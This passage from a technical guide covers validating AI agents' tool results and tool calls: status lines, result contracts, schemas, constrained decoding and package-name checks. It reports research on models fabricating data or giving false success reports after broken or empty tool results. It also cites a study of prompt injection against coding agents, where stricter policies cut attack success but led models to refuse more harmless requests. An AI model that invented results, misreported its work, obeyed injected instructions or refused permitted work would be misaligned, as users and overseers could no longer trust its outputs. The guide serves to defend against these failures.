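Across four sets of runs, 99.69% to 99.89% of the responses that declared FAILED were honest reports, so when the harness finds that line, it can stop the task or fetch the data another way. Responses without the line were fabrications 45.8% to 49.1% of the time. The harness can hold these responses back and ask the model again, which is better than discarding them because about half were not fabrications.

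Singh proposed a different detector, which flags a response if the tool returned nothing usable and the response contains a phrase such as "not authorized" or "privacy". On the runs with the neutral prompt, it raised no false alarms but missed the one invented refusal, in which the model cited the limits of its functions instead of a policy. A fixed status line is easier to work with because searching for it doesn't require predicting how a model will phrase an excuse.

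A model can correctly report FAILED and still give a false explanation of what went wrong, as Sethi and colleagues saw in some responses. A carefully designed harness would therefore drop the model's explanation and show the user a fixed message or the tool's actual output.

OK deserves much less trust. It means that the model noticed no problem, which is also true of every agent that accepts partial data without question. Code that lets an action proceed because the model printed OK still relies on the model's judgement, even though the harness makes the final comparison. The status line therefore combines a written instruction with a code check. The instruction gets the model to state its judgement in a form that code can read, and the code enforces that judgement but can't correct it.

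### Good data and longer tasks

Every tool result in the benchmark was broken, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data. A model that printed FAILED every time would have scored a perfect 0%. In real use most lookups succeed, and an agent that refused one good result in twenty might be worse than one that occasionally invents a value.

The honesty clause reduced correct answers from Kaynar and colleagues' agents by less than one percentage point, but stronger instructions have done more harm. Xiao's cautious prompt made two of three models fail ordinary tasks more often. *CARI* (2026) reports a steeper trade-off for coding agents that met malicious instructions in the output of programs they ran. With a general warning, attacks succeeded 94.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0% against GPT-5.4-mini. An explicit policy cut these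 rates to 6.0% and 11.3% but reduced compliance with harmless requests to 60.7% and 20.7%. Builders can measure how much the status line interferes with ordinary work on their own systems by running it on lookups they know succeeded and counting how often the model prints FAILED.

The benchmark also asks for one value from one tool, so the model writes the status line right after the broken result, when the check is needed. In longer tasks the model can invent data earlier, as the email agent did. That agent would very likely have written OK in a status line before the Telegram summary, because the most recent tool result, the decoder's output, did contain an email. Requiring a status line after every tool result would have made the model assess the preview as soon as it received it. Even then, it could have taken `body.size: 0` for a successful reading of an empty message.

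## Checking tool results before the model reads them

With a status line, the model has to judge a result it has already read. The harness can instead check the result first, in ordinary code, and withhold it if it fails the check. Models mostly report a failure honestly when the result signals it, so Sethi and colleagues predict that adding a signal to failures that lack one, as tool results enter the system, would reduce dishonest answers without any change to the model. They leave testing this prediction to future work.

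A *result contract* is a set of deterministic checks, written for one tool, that determine whether the model may read a result as data. If the result fails, the model gets an explicit error instead.

### What an explicit error changes

Kaynar and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to testing the prediction. In each of 27 tasks, they broke the same tool call and varied only what the agent got back: plausible but incomplete data, a valid but empty result, or a message that the data was unavailable. They ran each version 324 times, three times for every combination of task and model.

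| What the tool returned | Fabricated | Correct | Reported failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | 35.2% | 42.0% | 22.8% |
| A valid, empty result | 19.8% | 55.6% | 24.7% |
| An explicit denial | 16.0% | 60.5% | 23.5% |

Replacing the incomplete data with a denial removed more than half of the fabrications. The share of honest failures hardly changed, so correct answers replaced almost all of the removed fabrications. This is probably because agents that received a denial looked for another source, while agents that received incomplete data had no reason to. All the tasks offered a second source. In a system with only one source for a value, the same denial could at best lead the agent to report the failure honestly.

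An empty result prevented fabrication almost as well as a denial. The difference was 12 runs out of 324, too few to rank the two with confidence. Results varied more between models: with DeepSeek-V4, fabrication fell from 25% on incomplete data to zero on a denial, but with Llama 3.1 8B only from 37% to 33%. A builder who uses a small model can't rely on a clear error message alone to prevent fabrication.

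The researchers chose each broken result themselves, so these figures show what a contract would gain if it caught every incomplete result and never rejected a good one. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) tested safeguards that had to work on the results as they came. Its workbench records an agent's tool responses, replays them with one response altered, then repeats the run with a safeguard in place. On a Llama model, the weakest of five agents, a wrapper that handles results according to their schema raised the pass rate on silently empty results from 1 in 10 to 4 in 10, and all the safeguards together raised it to 7 in 10. Each fault had only ten scenarios, so the rise from 1 to 4 could be partly luck. Pass rates on outdated, contradictory and irrelevant results barely improved.

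An explicit error can also trigger other safeguards. Kaynar and colleagues tried a second model that supervises the agent only after an error appears. It never acted in 224 of 324 runs with partial data, because a truncated result shows no error. A contract that turned the partial result into an error would have triggered the supervisor.

### The checks in a contract

A bank balance, a list of orders and an email must meet different requirements to be usable, so each tool needs its own contract specifying them. It makes sense to run the checks that need the least computation first.

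The contract starts with a schema that lists the fields the task needs and the type of each. A schema that requires a number for an account balance rejects the two worst cases in the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues, a redaction mark and a string of unreadable characters. The schema should also forbid null, which programs use to mark a missing value, wherever the task needs a value.

A tool can return null even when the data exists. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific databases and the software that connects agents to them. One database, BiGG Models, returned null for the organism of a metabolic model, although the organism appeared in the search results on its website. A schema that accepts "text or null" passes this result, and an agent could easily report that the organism is unknown. The audit confirmed 91 silent failures,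 including 52 in the databases' own APIs and 25 in the wrappers, the code that adapts an API for the agent. The researchers selected databases whose documentation already hinted at problems, so the count doesn't show how common such failures are.

A tool result can have the correct types and still contain no useful data. For example, a basic schema accepts an empty string or "[REDACTED]" as a customer name. The contract therefore sets a minimum requirement for each field, such as one readable character, a number within a plausible range, a status from a fixed list, or an identifier in the right pattern.

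Completeness is harder to check because the records that arrive don't show whether others are missing. Singh and colleagues give the example of an API that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which the agent then presents as "the records". They observed this kind of failure with EMDB, an archive of electron-microscopy data. If the source states a total, the contract compares it with the number of records received. If the source supplies a marker for the next page, the list is incomplete. If the source provides neither, the contract can send a separate query to count the records, which would have caught the half-read revenue table in the tests by Kaynar and colleagues. A list exactly as long as a known page limit may also be incomplete.

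Whether a tool result is complete depends on the request. Ten orders fully answer a request for the ten latest orders but only partly answer a request for all orders, so the contract has to check the result against the call.

To check freshness, the contract compares a date in the result with a maximum age. In one of Mazumder and Lia's scenarios, the user asked for India's most recent population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure of about 1.21 billion, when a 2024 estimate gave about 1.43 billion. The result included the year, yet three of the five agents presented the old figure as current. Mazumder and Lia suggest that handling such faults requires reasoning about time that a wrapper around the tool may not supply. Here, comparing two years would have been enough, but only if the contract had a way to detect that the user wanted a current figure, because the same record correctly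 answers a question about 2011. A builder can set one age limit for values that are always live, such as stock levels, and add a date parameter to tools that also serve historical questions.

The last check is whether the source ran the query that the agent sent. A schema cannot detect the kind of dropped filter that Dip and colleagues found. If the API returns a copy of the query it ran, the contract compares that copy with the request. If the API returns records, the contract can test them. In an example from tianpan.co's *The Tool Result Validation Gap*, an agent asks for orders from the last seven days, and code can verify that every returned timestamp falls in that window. If the API returns only a count, the contract can repeat the query without the filter. Identical counts suggest that the API ignored the filter, although they also occur when every record matches.

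### Five outcomes

Each result gets exactly one of five outcomes, and only *usable* and *confirmed empty* reach the model as data.

| Outcome | When it applies | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Usable | The result passes every check | The data |
| Confirmed empty | The source ran the right query over complete data and found nothing | A statement that nothing matched, with the scope of the search |
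| Partial | The data is valid but some of it is missing | An error with the amount missing and how to fetch it |
| Failed | The tool reported an error or timed out, the data is too old, or the source ran a different query | An error with the cause |
| Malformed | The harness cannot parse the result, or a required value is null, redacted or of the wrong type | An error that names the faulty field |

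The outcomes need separate names because the agent should respond to them differently. It should retry after a timeout and fetch the next page of a partial list, but repeating a query with a bad filter will return the same wrong answer. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026) describes a framework for scientific agents that makes similar distinctions. Its harness catches every program error and returns it as an ordinary result with a status. For refusals, it adds codes that distinguish, for example, a missing parameter from a denied capability or a provider failure.

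A good error message is short and specific, such as "PARTIAL: received 500 of 1,244 orders. No total can be computed yet. Request page 2." This message leaves out the 500 orders because a plain denial did well in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment. A clear label might also make the orders safe for the model to read, but the experiment did not test labelled partial data. The message should also leave out the tool's raw error text. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends returning only the category of failure, because stack traces and similar internal details can help an attacker.

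AWS also recommends logging every truncation so that an agent doesn't reason from a partial response without anyone noticing. The log helps the people who run the system, but the model doesn't normally read it, so the harness also has to add a note to the tool result that the response was truncated.

If the contract itself breaks, for example because its code crashes on an unusual date, the harness should treat the result as failed. This is a *fail-closed* design, which blocks a result when the check cannot be completed. A *fail-open* design would pass the result to the model unchecked, even though unusual results most need checking.

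*ToolGate* (2026) extends the idea from single results to the whole run. Each tool has a postcondition, a test that its result must pass before the harness adds it to a separate state of trusted facts. If a result fails, the harness excludes that tool and tries the next suitable one. If no tool's result passes, the run ends in a declared failure. The model reasons from a summary of the trusted state, which therefore excludes rejected values.

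### The email through two contracts

The email agent saw only a 2 KB preview, which contained `body.size: 0`. A careless contract for the mail tool might contain a single rule:

```
required: body.size, a whole number of at least 0
```

Both the preview and the complete email satisfy the rule, so the rule cannot distinguish them. A strict parser for JSON, the text format of the mail data, would probably still have rejected the preview, because cutting JSON off in the middle leaves brackets unclosed. But a check that only searches for the field would accept the preview, as would a tolerant parser that closes the brackets itself.

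A better contract requires text that the harness can decode. It runs on the full output, before anything shortens it:

```
check_email(requested_id, output):

1. If the command failed or timed out:            FAILED
2. Parse the full output strictly as JSON.
   If parsing fails:                              MALFORMED
3. If the message type or ID is missing:          MALFORMED
   If the ID is not requested_id:                 FAILED
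4. If a multipart section lists no parts:         PARTIAL
5. For each text part that is not an attachment:
      if size is above 0 and data is missing:     PARTIAL
      decode data from base64
      if decoding fails:                          MALFORMED
      if the text has fewer bytes than size:      PARTIAL
6. If any part contains readable text:            USABLE
7. If no part does, and the snippet is empty:     CONFIRMED EMPTY
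8. Otherwise:                                     MALFORMED
```

The 2 KB preview fails at step 2. Even if a tolerant parser had repaired it, the preview would have had no part with text to decode, so the contract could not have marked it usable. The complete email passes at step 6 because the contract checks the contents of `parts` and ignores the zero at the top.

Step 5 compares lengths because text that has been cut short can still decode without an error. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters, so a string cut after a multiple of four characters decodes into a shorter text. Gmail reports the size of each part separately, so the contract can check the decoded text's length against it.

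Some emails really are empty. A relative may send a photo with no message, and a colleague may put the whole message in the subject line. The madewithlove post proposes that an email whose body decodes to nothing should never reach the step where the agent decodes it and decides what to do. Taken literally, that rule would block both emails. The contract lets them through at step 7, but first checks the *snippet*, a short extract of the email's text that Gmail supplies in a separate field. If the snippet contains text but the email's parts don't, one of them is wrong and the email goes to step 8. If both are empty, the model receives a statement such as "The complete message was checked. It has no body text. Subject: Sunday. Attachment: one photo." The agent can then file the photo, and there is no missing text for it to make up.

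When an email is usable, the contract passes on the decoded text instead of the raw JSON. The model then doesn't have to write a decode command, the step where the email agent inserted made-up content. The decoded text is also usually much shorter, so the harness is less likely to truncate it.

Programmers call this design "parse, don't validate", after the title of a 2019 essay by Alexis King. A validator checks raw data and returns a yes or no, but the rest of the program goes on using the raw data. A parser returns a new value that can exist only if the check succeeded, so later code cannot skip the check by accident. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and others developed *language-theoretic security*, which applies a similar rule to hostile input. A program should check that the whole input matches a precise grammar before it acts on any part. The email agent broke this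 rule when it acted on a preview.

### When nothing matches

The contract can confirm that an email is empty by inspecting the message itself. An empty list of search results contains no records to inspect, so every check on returned records passes.

*“Not found” is not “does not exist”*, an essay on agents that search, describes an agent that searched a chat workspace to verify an event for a user. One of its queries put a person's display name in a field that expected an ID. The API accepted the malformed filter and returned an empty list, and the agent wrongly told the user that the event had never happened. The agent had run a test query to confirm that the search worked, but that query didn't use the faulty filter.

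The essay recommends a *positive control*, a search for a record known to exist that uses the same filters as the real search. In its demonstration with four chat messages, a search for "alpha" in channel CH01 on 3 January returns nothing. The control searches for "beta" with the same channel and date and has to find message M03. If it does, both filters work and the empty result is accepted. If the control also returns nothing, the outcome is *failed*. The demonstration also records whether each search returned everything it found. A search capped at one result is marked `complete: false`, and the checking program does not use it to conclude that anything is absent.

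A positive control shows that the filters work, but not that the index covers every message or that the user's wording matches the text. It also doubles the number of queries and needs a suitable known record, which the builder would have to add in some systems. The extra work is easiest to justify when an agent will act on an absence, for example by deleting a supposed duplicate or telling a nurse that a patient has no allergies. For allergies, a record system that stores an explicit entry for "no known allergies" is a better source, because the tool then returns a positive finding and an empty list always means that something is missing.

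### What the Model Context Protocol provides

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tool servers to agent software (the "client"). *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification dated 28 July 2026, supports result contracts in two ways.

A server may publish an `outputSchema` for each tool. If it does, its structured results must conform to the schema, and clients should validate them, though they may skip validation if they have a reason.

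Results can also carry an `isError` flag for failures such as an API outage or an invalid date. Clients should pass these errors to the model so that it can correct itself. Faults in the request itself, such as a call to an unknown tool, are reported separately as protocol errors, and clients may choose whether to show them to the model. A contract can set `isError` to true on every partial, failed or malformed result.

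The protocol leaves the content of the schema to the developer, and a typical schema is weak. One example in the specification describes a tool that lists all users as an array of records, each with an ID, a name and an email address. An empty array or only the first half of the users would satisfy that schema. Another example requires a temperature in Celsius but sets no range, so it would accept −500. JSON Schema, the language these schemas are written in, can set a range or a minimum length, but it cannot compare a list with the total in the source's database, or a date with today's. It can label a string as base64, but validators do not decode the string by default.

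In the current version, every result has a `resultType`, normally `complete`, which means that the server has finished handling the call and is not waiting for more input. The data may still be incomplete. The structured part of a result may be any JSON value, including null, if the schema permits it. An optional annotation can give the time when the content last changed, which helps with checking freshness, but the page defines no field to show whether a list is complete.

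Few servers seem to use even the existing features for structured output. The *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey* examined the code of 22 popular servers in June 2026. Eighteen returned only text, three also returned structured data, and one, from the database company Supabase, had output schemas in its code that never reached the client. Eight of the text-only servers sent JSON that a client could still parse and check. The other ten sent mostly prose, markdown or similar formats, from which a contract can extract much less. The servers were chosen to illustrate different approaches, so the proportions are only indicative. Still, a builder who connects an agent to existing servers should expect to write most contracts on the client side.

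In August 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol acknowledged a related weakness. A tool result can contain the same output in more than one form, and a server's developer cannot know which form a given client will show the model. The maintainers plan to standardise on one clear contract.

### What can go wrong after the check

A contract protects the model only if the model receives what the contract approved. In the email run, a check on the full 52 KB message would have passed it, and the harness would then have cut it to 2 KB. Applying the size limit before or during the check avoids this problem. If an email's text is too long, the contract can split it and return each piece as the complete answer to a narrower request, such as one for characters 1 to 20,000 of 48,000. The agent can then request more of the text, and no later step needs to shorten the piece.

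Frameworks can alter results in less visible ways. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) sent 18 prepared results, all valid under the protocol's 2025 version, through four frameworks and recorded what came out at each stage. Google's framework preserved everything the main tests required. OpenAI's kept the error flag for application code but left it out of the input it prepared for the model. Microsoft's omitted the flag from the final request to the model's provider. OpenAI's framework and LangChain's adapter each preserved three of four ordinary structured results for application code, but kept only one of the four as structured data on the path to the model.

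Patodiya did not run any models, so the effect on their answers is unknown. The results are also specific to particular software versions. Even so, builders have good reason to put the outcome in the text of the result as well as in the flag. If the message begins with "FAILED", the model can read it even when the framework drops `isError`. Builders can also use Patodiya's method as a test by sending a known broken result through the framework, capturing the request just before it leaves for the provider, and checking that the error is still there.

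### How strict to be

When a contract rejects good results, the agent loses a working tool, and after enough false alarms somebody will switch the contract off. Strict schemas are prone to this because APIs change. If a provider adds a field, a schema that forbids unknown fields will reject every later result. Protocol changes can cause the same problem. A Model Context Protocol proposal widened structured results from objects to any JSON value, so a client that still accepts only objects would now reject a valid list.

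Network engineers have argued for decades over how strictly software should check the messages it receives. In 1980, Jon Postel wrote in an early specification of TCP, one of the internet's core protocols, that software should be conservative in what it sends and liberal in what it accepts. This *robustness principle* helped early systems work together. But Martin Thomson and David Schinazi argue in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (2023) that when receivers tolerate faulty messages, nobody repairs the senders, and every later program has to tolerate the same faults.

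Patodiya compared strict and lenient ways of reading tool results. The strict reader looked for structured data only in its proper field, while the lenient one also tried to parse the accompanying text when that field was absent. Over 96 observations, the lenient reader raised exact matches from 49 to 74, but it also raised wrong values from none to five, and values returned for fields that did not exist in the source from two to nine. In one prepared case, the structured data contained the decision "deny" and the text contained "allow". With OpenAI's default settings, the lenient reader returned "allow". Patodiya included such conflicts on purpose, so real results would probably produce fewer errors. But agents handle this kind of error worst, because the wrong value is plausible and shows no sign of a fault.

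This suggests that a contract should be lenient about differences that cannot change the meaning, such as extra fields or key order, and strict about everything else. It should not choose between two conflicting values or close the brackets of a truncated record. When a required field disappears, the contract should reject the result and alert the builder. A sudden rise in rejections usually means the API has changed and the contract needs an update, so the rate is worth monitoring. Keeping the contract consistent with the tool's documentation also helps. The framework in *Research-Native by Construction* generates both the description that the model reads and the rule that the validator enforces from a single source, so the two always change together.

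## Checking the form of the model's tool calls

Result contracts check what a tool returns. The harness can also check each tool call against the schema for that tool's arguments before running it. Suppose a shop's agent has a `refund` tool with two arguments. The `order_id` must be the letter A followed by six digits, and the `reason` must be `damaged`, `late` or `wrong_item`. A call with the reason `broken` violates the schema, and the harness can catch it without any information about the order.

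### Two ways to enforce a schema

The simpler method is to validate the call after the model writes it. If the call breaks the schema, the harness doesn't run it and returns an error such as "reason must be damaged, late or wrong_item". The model then tries again, up to a limit the builder sets. This works with any model, and the check can include any rule ordinary code can test.

*Constrained decoding* stops the model from writing an invalid call in the first place. A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the decoder, the code that picks the next token, normally chooses among all of them. A constrained decoder first sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero. It then divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again:

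```
new probability = old probability / Z    if the schema allows the token
                = 0                      otherwise
```

Suppose a customer writes "I want my money back for order A104882" and gives no reason. The model has written the order number and is about to write the value of `reason`. The probabilities below are made up, and for simplicity each value is one token.

| Next token | Before masking | Allowed by the schema | After masking |
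|---|---|---|---|
| `unknown` | 0.60 | no | 0 |
| `damaged` | 0.20 | yes | 0.56 |
| `late` | 0.12 | yes | 0.33 |
| `wrong_item` | 0.04 | yes | 0.11 |
| anything else | 0.04 | no | 0 |

Here Z is 0.36, so the probability of `damaged` rises from 0.20 to 0.20 / 0.36, or about 0.56. The call is certain to satisfy the schema, but the mask has ruled out the right value, `unknown`, so the call contains a guess instead.

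### Reliability and cost

Current models usually follow a schema even when it isn't enforced. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), GPT-5.6 complied with the schema on 98.8% of 2,761 test prompts with the provider's strict mode off. At that rate, an agent that makes hundreds of calls would still produce several invalid ones, so the harness needs to check each call or mask invalid tokens during generation.

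A mask is only available for schemas that the provider accepts. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) had six models extract data from 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with each provider's structured-output mode. Valid output fell from 51% to 37%. One reason was that all three providers rejected a schema for CVs in structured mode, though the models had filled it in validly 26 times out of 42 from the prompt. According to the documentation that Ferguson and colleagues cite, Google's API may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and Anthropic's doesn't allow recursive ones. Most tool calls have far smaller schemas, so this matters less for agents than for document extraction. For large or complex schemas, validating the output and retrying may be better. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) cites evidence that this can cover more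 real-world schemas than constrained decoding alone.

Builders have also worried that forcing a format makes the model's answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested the same prompts with and without a mask to separate the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. On six open-weight models, asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. Three newer closed models (GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast) lost at most two points with JSON on any of the three reasoning tests, and often improved.

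*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect little harm from the mask itself. It proves that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the prompt, the reasoning and the expected format stay the same. This is because the decoder divides the probability of the correct token at each step by Z, which is never more than 1. The proof assumes that the correct answer satisfies the schema. In the refund example it doesn't, so the mask reduces its probability to zero.

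A mask can still make a small model's calls less accurate. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 200 requests to schedule a meeting. Every call was schema-valid with or without a mask, so the mask had no invalid calls to repair, but the share of correct calls fell from 91.5% to 48.0% with it. In one case the user asked for a 30-minute meeting and the model booked 180 minutes. One possible explanation is that a validator accepts fields in any order and with any spacing, while a decoder may enforce one arrangement that the model wouldn't otherwise have produced.

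Lee and colleagues and Ray both recommend letting the model reason in free text and imposing the format only at the end. For an agent, this means applying the mask only to the tool call. Tight schemas also help. When Nguyen and colleagues restricted answers to a plausible set, such as exactly four letters for a puzzle with a four-letter solution, accuracy rose by up to 17.4%.

### The checks in order

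Whichever method enforces the schema, the harness needs to establish the same few facts about a call. It makes sense to start with those that need no outside information:

1. The tool exists. Its name is on the list that the harness gave the model.
2. The arguments are the right ones. Every required argument is present, and there are none that the schema doesn't define.
3. Each value has the right type, such as a whole number for a duration.
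4. Each value is within its limits, such as a range, a fixed list or a pattern.
5. Each identifier refers to something that exists.

Ordinary code handles the first four reliably. Gecko, a simulator that tests an agent's calls before the real tools run, applies almost the same rules. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Gecko*, 2026), the simulator's checks caught every error of form and rejected no correct arguments.

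Rejecting undefined arguments guards against the silently dropped filters that Dip and colleagues found. If the tool's schema lists the accepted filters and forbids all others, the harness rejects a call with a misnamed filter before it reaches the API.

The model should also see the schema. Gurram's harness gave models each tool's name and description but not its parameters, so the models wrote `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`. When Gurram showed GPT-4o-mini the schemas in a repeat run, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

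Failed checks can also help the model choose a tool. In *Try, Check and Retry*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) split a long list of tools into groups, had the model propose a call from each group, and discarded proposals with a wrong tool name, wrong arguments or wrong types. The model then chose again from the remaining tools. With 20 tools available, this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score from 29.48% to 54.58%, though the grouping probably accounts for part of the gain.

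Some rules exist only in a tool's description. A stock-price tool may accept any string as its `symbol` but work only with a ticker such as AAPL, so "Apple Inc." passes the type check but fails when the tool runs. Zhang and colleagues used a second language model to look for such errors, and it caught between 63% and 71% of them. A builder can often turn the description into a rule that code can check, such as a pattern that allows only one to five capital letters, though this pattern would also accept a ticker that doesn't exist.

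### Identifiers that refer to nothing

An invented order number can match the pattern. `A104882` and `A104883` look equally valid, and only a lookup can show that the shop never issued the second one.

*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) describes what can happen without a lookup. An agent running on Qwen3-32B had twelve tools for analysing factory data, all of which accepted any text as an identifier. When a user asked about defects at the bonding station, the model made up a plausible identifier for it, the query returned no rows, and the agent reported that quality there was excellent. In a controlled test with 72 tool calls, the model invented 43% of the identifiers.

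If the model invents a station ID, a result contract detects only a valid query with an empty result. A check on the call can return the error "no station has this ID", and models mostly handle signalled failures like this honestly. If there are only a few valid IDs, the builder can list them in the schema so that a constrained decoder cannot output any others. This prevents invented IDs, but the model can still choose a real ID for the wrong station.

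Checking that an order exists is also not enough, because the order may belong to another customer or have been refunded already. The harness can find this out only by reading the shop's current records.

### Invented package names

Software packages are the best-measured case of invented identifiers. Programmers install shared code by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a coding agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the command normally just fails. But anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker who finds out which names models tend to invent can publish malicious code under them. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

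Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of package names that did not exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. Commercial models averaged 5.2% in 2024, so the rate has changed little in two years. 104 invented names appeared in the answers of all five models, so a malicious package with one of those names could reach users of several providers.

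A registry lookup catches most of these. The harness takes the name from the install command and requests its page from the registry. A status of 200 means the package exists, and 404 means it doesn't. A timeout or server error doesn't show whether the package exists, so a fail-closed gate blocks the installation until the lookup succeeds. Churilov used a stricter test, counting a name as absent only if two different lookup methods agreed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. An agent can't wait that long to install a package, so this test suits a study better than a gate.

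The lookup fails when somebody has registered the invented name, because it then approves the name. Within about six months, this had happened to 25 of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models invented, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. That is only about 1%, but those are the names for which a wrong installation does the most damage. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malware.

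Lookalikes are a more common problem. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) examined 179 package names from local coding models that a classifier had flagged as hallucinated. Half of them existed on PyPI, so they would have passed a lookup, although their metadata looked suspicious. One of these was `skimage`, but the real project is called `scikit-image`. Suspicious metadata doesn't prove that a package is malicious, but a user who wanted the image library would still have got the wrong package.

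A lookup of the same name can also wrongly reject good code. A Python program that uses `scikit-image` correctly contains `import skimage`, because a package's import name can differ from its install name. Churilov's earlier versions counted many such import names as inventions, and correcting this removed 26 names from the list that all five models shared. A gate should therefore check install commands and leave import lines alone. For stronger protection, a builder can allow only packages from an approved list and have a person review additions. This also blocks newly registered names but adds some delay.

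### When the schema forces an invention

The schema is a safeguard, but it can also lead the model to fabricate a value. This happens, as in the refund example, when the schema requires a value that the model doesn't have and provides no way to mark it as missing.

Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, tested this by asking thirteen models the same unanswerable question in three formats. Each model received a social-media post with counts of likes and replies, but not the replies themselves, and had to describe how people had reacted. The three formats were prose, a JSON form that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null, and a JSON form that required a value in every field. Most of the rates below come from 40 trials.

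| Model | Invented in prose | Invented with a way out | Invented with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine open-weight models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

The effect is clearest in GPT-5.5, which always invented a reaction when it had no way to decline but almost never did when it could. Haiku's 0% has a different cause. It refused to fill in the required form and wrote prose every time, which is honest but would crash software that expects JSON.

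The type of field also matters. In a second test, the models received support tickets for untranscribed phone calls. GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials, because that field accepted only values from a fixed list. It never invented a customer quotation, because that field accepted free text and the model could write "no quote available". Usman's results therefore suggest starting with fixes to required fields that have a fixed list of values.

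A written warning did not make up for a bad schema. Usman told the models not to infer sentiment, which cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. When the schema had required fields, the same instruction had no effect on four of six models, although each model had only ten trials.

Retries can make the model more likely to invent a value. If the harness rejects a refund call with the error "order_id is required", the easiest way for the model to pass the check is to write an order number, whether or not the customer gave one. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models tended to fill missing parameters with plausible values when they should have asked the user.

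The original schema for the refund tool looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A[0-9]{6}$"},
    "reason": {"enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item"]}
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "reason"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The smallest repair is to make both fields *nullable*, so that the model must still write each field but may give null as its value:

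```json
"order_id": {"type": ["string", "null"], "pattern": "^A[0-9]{6}$"},
"reason": {"enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item", null]}
```

The harness then has to stop and ask the customer when it gets a null. Passing the null on to the payment system would only move the problem there.

A larger change gives the model a separate `missing_input` branch:

```json
{
  "anyOf": [
    {
      "type": "object",
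      "properties": {
        "status": {"const": "ready"},
        "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^A[0-9]{6}$"},
        "reason": {"enum": ["damaged", "late", "wrong_item"]}
      },
      "required": ["status", "order_id", "reason"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    },
    {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": {"const": "missing_input"},
        "missing": {
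          "type": "array",
          "items": {"enum": ["order_id", "reason"]},
          "minItems": 1
        }
      },
      "required": ["status", "missing"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  ]
}
```

The branch prevents incomplete refunds from reaching the payment system and identifies exactly what the harness needs to ask for. If the model writes `status` first, it has to decide whether it has the data before it fills in any, much like the status line that worked for Sethi and colleagues. Some providers may reject the branch because they support only part of JSON Schema. A second tool named `report_missing_input` would serve the same purpose.

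The evidence for the branch is indirect. When Claude Opus 4.8 was given the required fields for the untranscribed calls, it returned something similar, valid JSON of its own design with the status `insufficient_data` and a reason. Usman calls this a *structured refusal* and recommends it because a program can read it.

Neither repair is enough for every model. Sonnet and the open-weight models rarely used the way out in the social-media test. Usman also ran five open-weight models with constrained decoding that allowed "insufficient evidence" or null as a value. In about 200 trials, none used either value for the mood, themes or sample reaction. Builders who use such models should test them on inputs with missing data and, where possible, have code check that the data is present before asking the model to fill in the form.

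### A valid call can still be wrong

The 180-minute meeting passed every check of form. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found the same gap between valid form and correct values more generally. Nearly all the models it tested could produce valid JSON, but the best got only 83.0% of the values right when working from text.

Gurram measured the damage one such value does by running seven models twice on the same weather, calendar and medical tasks. In one run, after the model had written its first tool call, the harness replaced an argument with a wrong value that fitted the schema, such as Manchester for London, another patient's ID, or a date 180 days off. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate was 52.4% without the replacement and 74.5% with it.

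The average understates the harm because it includes many runs in which the agent never executed a call, so the wrong value had no effect. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation, the error rate rose by 44.7 percentage points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened in the altered runs, so the increase is not a clean estimate of cause and effect. The experiment also doesn't show how often models choose a wrong argument themselves, since the harness made the change.

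In 157 of the 286 pairs where only the altered run went wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the correct value. Checks of form gave no warning of the swapped arguments. A monitor that stopped the agent after its second tool or validation error fired in 3.2% of runs with a swapped argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

Gurram suggests comparing a tool call's arguments with the user's request. If the user asks about London and the call contains Manchester, code can hold the call back. The same rule would have caught 180 minutes where the user said 30. In a replay, such a check separated altered runs from normal ones, though partly because of how Gurram had built the alterations. The check works best for values the user states outright. "Next Tuesday" needs converting to a date first, and an order number the agent looked up earlier won't appear in the request.

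## Checking an action against current records before it runs

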